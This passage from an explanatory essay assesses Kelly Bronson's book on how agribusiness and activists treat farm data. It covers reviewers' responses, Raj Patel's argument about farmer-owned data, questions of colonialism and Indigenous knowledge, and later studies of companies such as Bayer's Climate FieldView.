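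A participant in the book club said that in research with Maori communities in New Zealand, people who gather data from their land or plants have to act as guardians of those data. Someone who thinks of data this way can hardly treat them as having come from nowhere.

Other movements already ask the questions that Bronson thinks this way of talking about data discourages. She told ETC Group that La Via Campesina, the international peasant movement, and other groups from the global South have led campaigns on data ownership. Strömberg notes that many peasant communities oppose digital agriculture outright, while others try to remake its tools along collective lines. Ruder and Wittman concluded that digital tools will serve farmers and food workers only if those groups can decide who uses the data and for what. Bronson's finding is therefore about a technically minded part of the food movement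 in the United States and Quebec.

### Can farmers' movements use the companies' data?

In *Is Data the Master's Tool?* (2026), Raj Patel asks a question that follows from Bronson's argument: whether data that companies have shaped for their own ends can ever serve their opponents. His title refers to the poet Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. The essay discusses *Head in the Cloud*, a February 2026 report on digital agriculture by IPES-Food, an expert panel on food systems. Patel sits on the panel and contributed to the report.

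Like Bronson, Patel turns to a colonial railway, but he draws a more hopeful lesson. Under British rule, trains carried tobacco out of the part of Gujarat where his family has land. In 1946 dairy farmers nearby founded the cooperative that became Amul, and they sent their milk to Bombay on the same lines. Patel suggests that soil carbon data a company collected to sell fertiliser could likewise show a farmer that she needs none. He cares most about who owns the platform and decides what to ask of the data.

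Patel calls data "raw material", the term Bronson warns about, but still asks who owns the data and who profits. This counts against her view that such language keeps people from asking. He remains undecided, however, and reports that Morgan Ody, La Via Campesina's general coordinator, defended the argument that such data might be the master's tool for good.

Bronson's point that people make data also poses a problem for Patel's hope, because new owners would inherit the old owners' choices about what to measure. Most farm data come from commodity crops, as Bronson notes, so a cooperative that took over Bayer's database would probably find little in it about growing several crops together and would have to collect those data itself. The farmer-led projects in *Head in the Cloud* mostly start from farmers' own knowledge. In some, farmers and researchers jointly breed crops for a changing climate.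 Patel notes that the most effective projects use no corporate data.

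## How have reviewers and later researchers judged the book?

Academic reviewers liked the book. In the *Journal of Agrarian Change* in April 2023, Sullivan, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, called it sharply argued and rich in evidence, and thought people well beyond academia should read it. A month later Strömberg, then a master's student in human ecology at Lund University in Sweden, recommended it in the *Journal of Agriculture, Food Systems, and Community Development* as an "exceptional starting point" for anyone who wants a critical view of digitalisation.

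The longest response came from an international book club for people interested in the sociology of food and farming. Legun and colleagues met online twice in November 2022 and published edited excerpts of the discussion in the *International Journal of Sociology of Agriculture and Food* in August 2023. All 16 participants are listed as authors, but the excerpts don't name the speakers, and the editors sometimes merged several people's comments into one. An objection in the review may therefore be one person's opinion, and some participants disagree with each other. The editors' summaries between the excerpts are a better guide to what the group as a whole thought.

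The publisher also quotes a fourth review, from *Sociologia Ruralis*. The reviewer found the book concise and called Bronson's wish to politicise how people see data "salutary". Publishers choose such passages to sell books, so this one is unlikely to show any reservations the reviewer had.

The reviewers agree that the concept is useful, and Sullivan and the book club both single out the comparison of companies with activists. Sullivan thinks this comparison sets the book apart from other critiques of digital farming. That seems right, because other scholars had already argued that digital tools strengthen the companies that dominate agriculture. Bronson's interview with a representative of a precision agriculture company, who told her, "Our biggest competitor is no longer Monsanto, it's Google", belongs to this more familiar half of her argument.

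All these reviewers study the social side of farming and technology, and they share many of Bronson's concerns about corporate power. They can judge well whether her concept helps with research like theirs, but an agronomist would be a better judge of whether the software gives good advice.

### Would the findings hold elsewhere?

Strömberg and the book club objected that the book is mostly about the West. The book club's editors wrote that the immaculate conception of data may be unique to North America.

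Bronson told ETC Group that the book does focus largely on North America. She started there because she thinks Canada, the United States and Australia may be ahead in adopting the full set of digital tools. Even in those countries, she said, the tools have spread less widely than genetically modified crops.

But the companies work across borders. In *Optimizing Stewardship of the Land*, a doctoral thesis that Bronson supervised at Ottawa, Marquis (2024) reports that Swiss-based Syngenta claims access to leading farm management platforms in the United States, Brazil, China and Eastern Europe. A researcher could repeat Bronson's interviews in Brazil, with Syngenta's staff and customers, to see whether they also talk about data as something nobody made.

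The book club also wondered whether data would seem so immaculate on small, mixed farms. There is some reason to doubt it. On a large canola farm, a sensor can record soil moisture without anyone noticing, but if a field worker goes from plot to plot with a questionnaire, the farmer can see who is making the data and ask what the data are for.

One participant was more concerned about whether smallholders would benefit enough from new apps to justify the time spent learning them. Another said that small gains in efficiency matter much less to other farmers than to growers of commodity crops. Bronson would probably agree with both, since she argues that companies design their software for large farms. But these comments suggest that smallholders may have less to fear from companies that misuse their data than from companies that ignore small farms and still attract the money that could have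 helped them.

### Colonialism and Indigenous knowledge

The book club thought Bronson had touched on the links between data and colonialism without exploring them. She does discuss colonial speeches about the telegraph and the railway. One participant also credited her with a parallel between today's companies and colonial officials in places such as India, both outsiders who define farmers by what they are missing. The officials said that farmers needed to learn scientific agriculture, and the companies say that farmers lack data.

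Another comment, which refers to Vandana Shiva, shows what a fuller treatment might have added. Shiva is an Indian activist who campaigns against "biopiracy", in which companies claim traditional knowledge about plants as their own property. Suppose a community has grown a drought-resistant sorghum for generations and a researcher records how. A company might require a licence to use the record, while an open-data activist might publish it for everyone. The community could object to both if it believes this knowledge should stay with the people who look after the crop. Companies and activists would then share an assumption about who may decide what happens to knowledge, which would be a more serious similarity than a shared way of speaking.

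In the same comment, the speaker says that most West African farmers reject the methods promoted by the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which the Gates Foundation supports. The speaker cites no survey, so the claim is better read as an impression.

Bronson's choice of region does not explain why Indigenous people are largely missing from the book, because they live and farm in Canada and the United States too. In her interview with ETC Group, she mentioned campaigns for Indigenous data sovereignty as part of activism around the world, not as something she had studied.

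A book club participant asked whether a Maori community could adapt digital tools to its own relationship with the land, or whether breaking knowledge into pieces of data would itself be incompatible with that relationship. Bronson can't answer this from her fieldwork, because the companies and activists she studied were both already keen to turn farming into data.

### Energy, minerals and labour

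Strömberg also wanted Bronson to connect data with the fossil fuels, rare-earth minerals and cheap labour that go into digital machinery. The book covers part of this. He notes that Bronson raises greenhouse gas emissions, and Sullivan praises her attention to the scientists and farmers who check soil readings and supply crop information to the software. The larger gap is in its coverage of the people who mine the minerals and build the machines, and of the energy this uses. Including these workers would fit Bronson's argument well, because talk of raw data hides their work too.

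The omission matters most for the claim that digital farming is greener. To test whether the environment benefits overall, a researcher would have to compare the savings in the field with the emissions from making the equipment and running the servers.

The possible savings are substantial. Marquis reports that synthetic fertiliser on Canadian crops caused emissions equivalent to 14.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2021. Strömberg's objection is a good reason to do the calculation, but he gives no comparable figure for digital equipment, so the result remains unclear.

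### Volume and promises

The book club made two theoretical points that went further than the objections about coverage. The first is that trusting data because of their volume differs from believing that nobody made them. One participant explained that people may accept that the data are bad and still trust Google's algorithms to sort them out.

That trust is partly justified, because if thousands of moisture probes each read slightly too high or too low at random, the errors mostly cancel out in the average. But if the engineers placed every probe too shallow, all the readings will share the same error, and collecting more won't correct it. So Bronson's reminder that people make data is useful even to a farmer who never thought data were pure.

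The second point is about where the money comes from. One participant said too few farmers take part for the data to mean much, and that companies are "hoarding empty, meaningless data". The companies could still profit if investors believed the data would be valuable one day, which another participant called "promise capitalism". A third thought companies had produced so much data that new businesses were growing up just to process it, which solves a problem for the data industry and not for farming.

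The view that companies' data are poor is hard to reconcile with some of Bronson's warnings. If a company's data are too poor to tell a farmer when to spray, they may also be too poor to show how much he would pay for seed. Both views can sometimes be right, because a database with unreliable soil readings could still contain good records of what each farm buys. So critics need to say which data they mean when they call them worthless or dangerous.

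Investors' expectations probably matter more for some companies than for others. Marquis describes how venture capital funds back many start-ups, hoping that a few will do extremely well. The funds get their money back when a start-up is sold or goes public, which can happen before anyone knows whether its advice works. Venture capital investment in Canadian agricultural companies reached a record $273 million in 2023.

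Marquis interviewed 18 people in Canadian farm technology, including founders and investors. One founder said he barely needed to explain his product's environmental benefits because his investors already understood that precision agriculture was "inherently better for the environment". This supports the book club's point, since a start-up can benefit from that belief without proving it.

John Deere depends less on such beliefs because it also sells tractors. According to Marquis and her co-authors, it expects user fees for its digital platform to provide 10 per cent of its annual revenue by the end of the decade. If farmers find the advice useless, many will presumably stop paying, and the shortfall will eventually appear in Deere's accounts.

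### The press

The book also reached readers outside universities. Glacier FarmMedia first published its article about the book in the *Manitoba Co-operator*, a farm newspaper. The article described the book as a call for readers to consider whose interests their data serve. Geralyn Wichers interviewed Bronson for a Glacier FarmMedia podcast episode, *‘Immaculate’ insights into your farm data*.

In *Research Money*, a Canadian publication on research and innovation, Lougheed connected the book with the calls for "evidence-based" policy that followed the Covid-19 pandemic. He concluded from it that hard numbers also reflect the values of the people who produce them. Bronson asked him where the activists who had campaigned about genetically modified crops had gone. ETC Group gave her the most time. When its interviewer, Zahra Moloo, asked whether there was any truth in the companies' promises,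 Bronson admitted that digital tools may raise yields.

This coverage was sympathetic and relied on Bronson's own account. Neither Glacier FarmMedia's article nor Lougheed's quotes anyone from Deere or Bayer, so readers did not learn how the companies would answer her claim that farmers pay twice. The interviews are useful for what Bronson says about her research, but they aren't independent evidence for it.

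### Later research

Some later writers cite the book only in passing. In a paper on farm platforms, ETC Group cites Bronson and another work for the claim that digital farming technologies sideline agroecological knowledge. The citation shows that campaigners find the book useful, but it adds no new evidence. Marquis also cites the book in passing, in discussing the power of agribusiness and the influence of imagined futures.

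Her thesis also contains new evidence. For the first of its three studies, Marquis analysed 254 Canadian news articles, government press releases and official reports from 2016 to 2022 to see how they connected digital agriculture with environmental sustainability. She found what she calls an "ideology of optimization", the belief that digital tools will find the best way to farm and that the environment will benefit as a result. In 2022, for example, the agriculture minister, Marie-Claude Bibeau, said that a funding programme would help farmers "optimize the stewardship of the land".

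Marquis's examples fit the idea that data are powerful better than the idea that they are raw, though she was not trying to test the immaculate conception of data. A farmer in one news article liked a product because it turned raw data into "intelligent data". For him, raw data were unfinished and became valuable only after processing. Another farmer wrote that the family farm had stayed profitable since the late 1800s because of people's decisions. Two examples are too few to show how common either view is, but a researcher could count how often the same 254 documents present data as raw, as powerful, or as both. That would provide the figures missing from Bronson's fieldwork.

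The third study, *Harvesting value* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024), comes closer to testing what Bronson says about companies. Marquis, Sarah Hackfort and Bronson examined licence agreements, privacy policies, financial reports and other documents from 14 companies, including European ones such as BASF, Claas and Yara.

Bronson helped conceive the study and revise the article, so it is not an independent check on her book. But Hackfort and Marquis collected and analysed the documents, many of which are public, so sceptics can examine them.

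The documents support Bronson's account of how companies keep customers. Semios, a Canadian company, lets farmers request their data but chooses the format and may refuse the request. Bayer charges $100 a year for one version of Climate FieldView but waives the fee for farmers who join a rewards programme that encourages them to buy its seeds and chemicals.

They also make her concern about insurance more concrete. Bronson had relied on one person in the industry, but in 2021 Farmers Edge announced its own insurance subsidiary, which is public evidence that a farm data company sees a business in insurance. The announcement does not confirm what that person told her about companies selling data sets, because Farmers Edge could use its data without selling them.

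The most interesting finding is that Climate FieldView dropped a promise not to use personal or aggregated farm data to set seed prices. The promise was in its privacy policy in 2019 but was gone by 2023. The authors say this may mean that Bayer has begun to use the data for pricing. The change is better evidence for Bronson's fear of price discrimination than suppliers' past behaviour, because it directly concerns farm data. But Bayer's lawyers may have removed the promise only to keep the option open or to shorten the policy.
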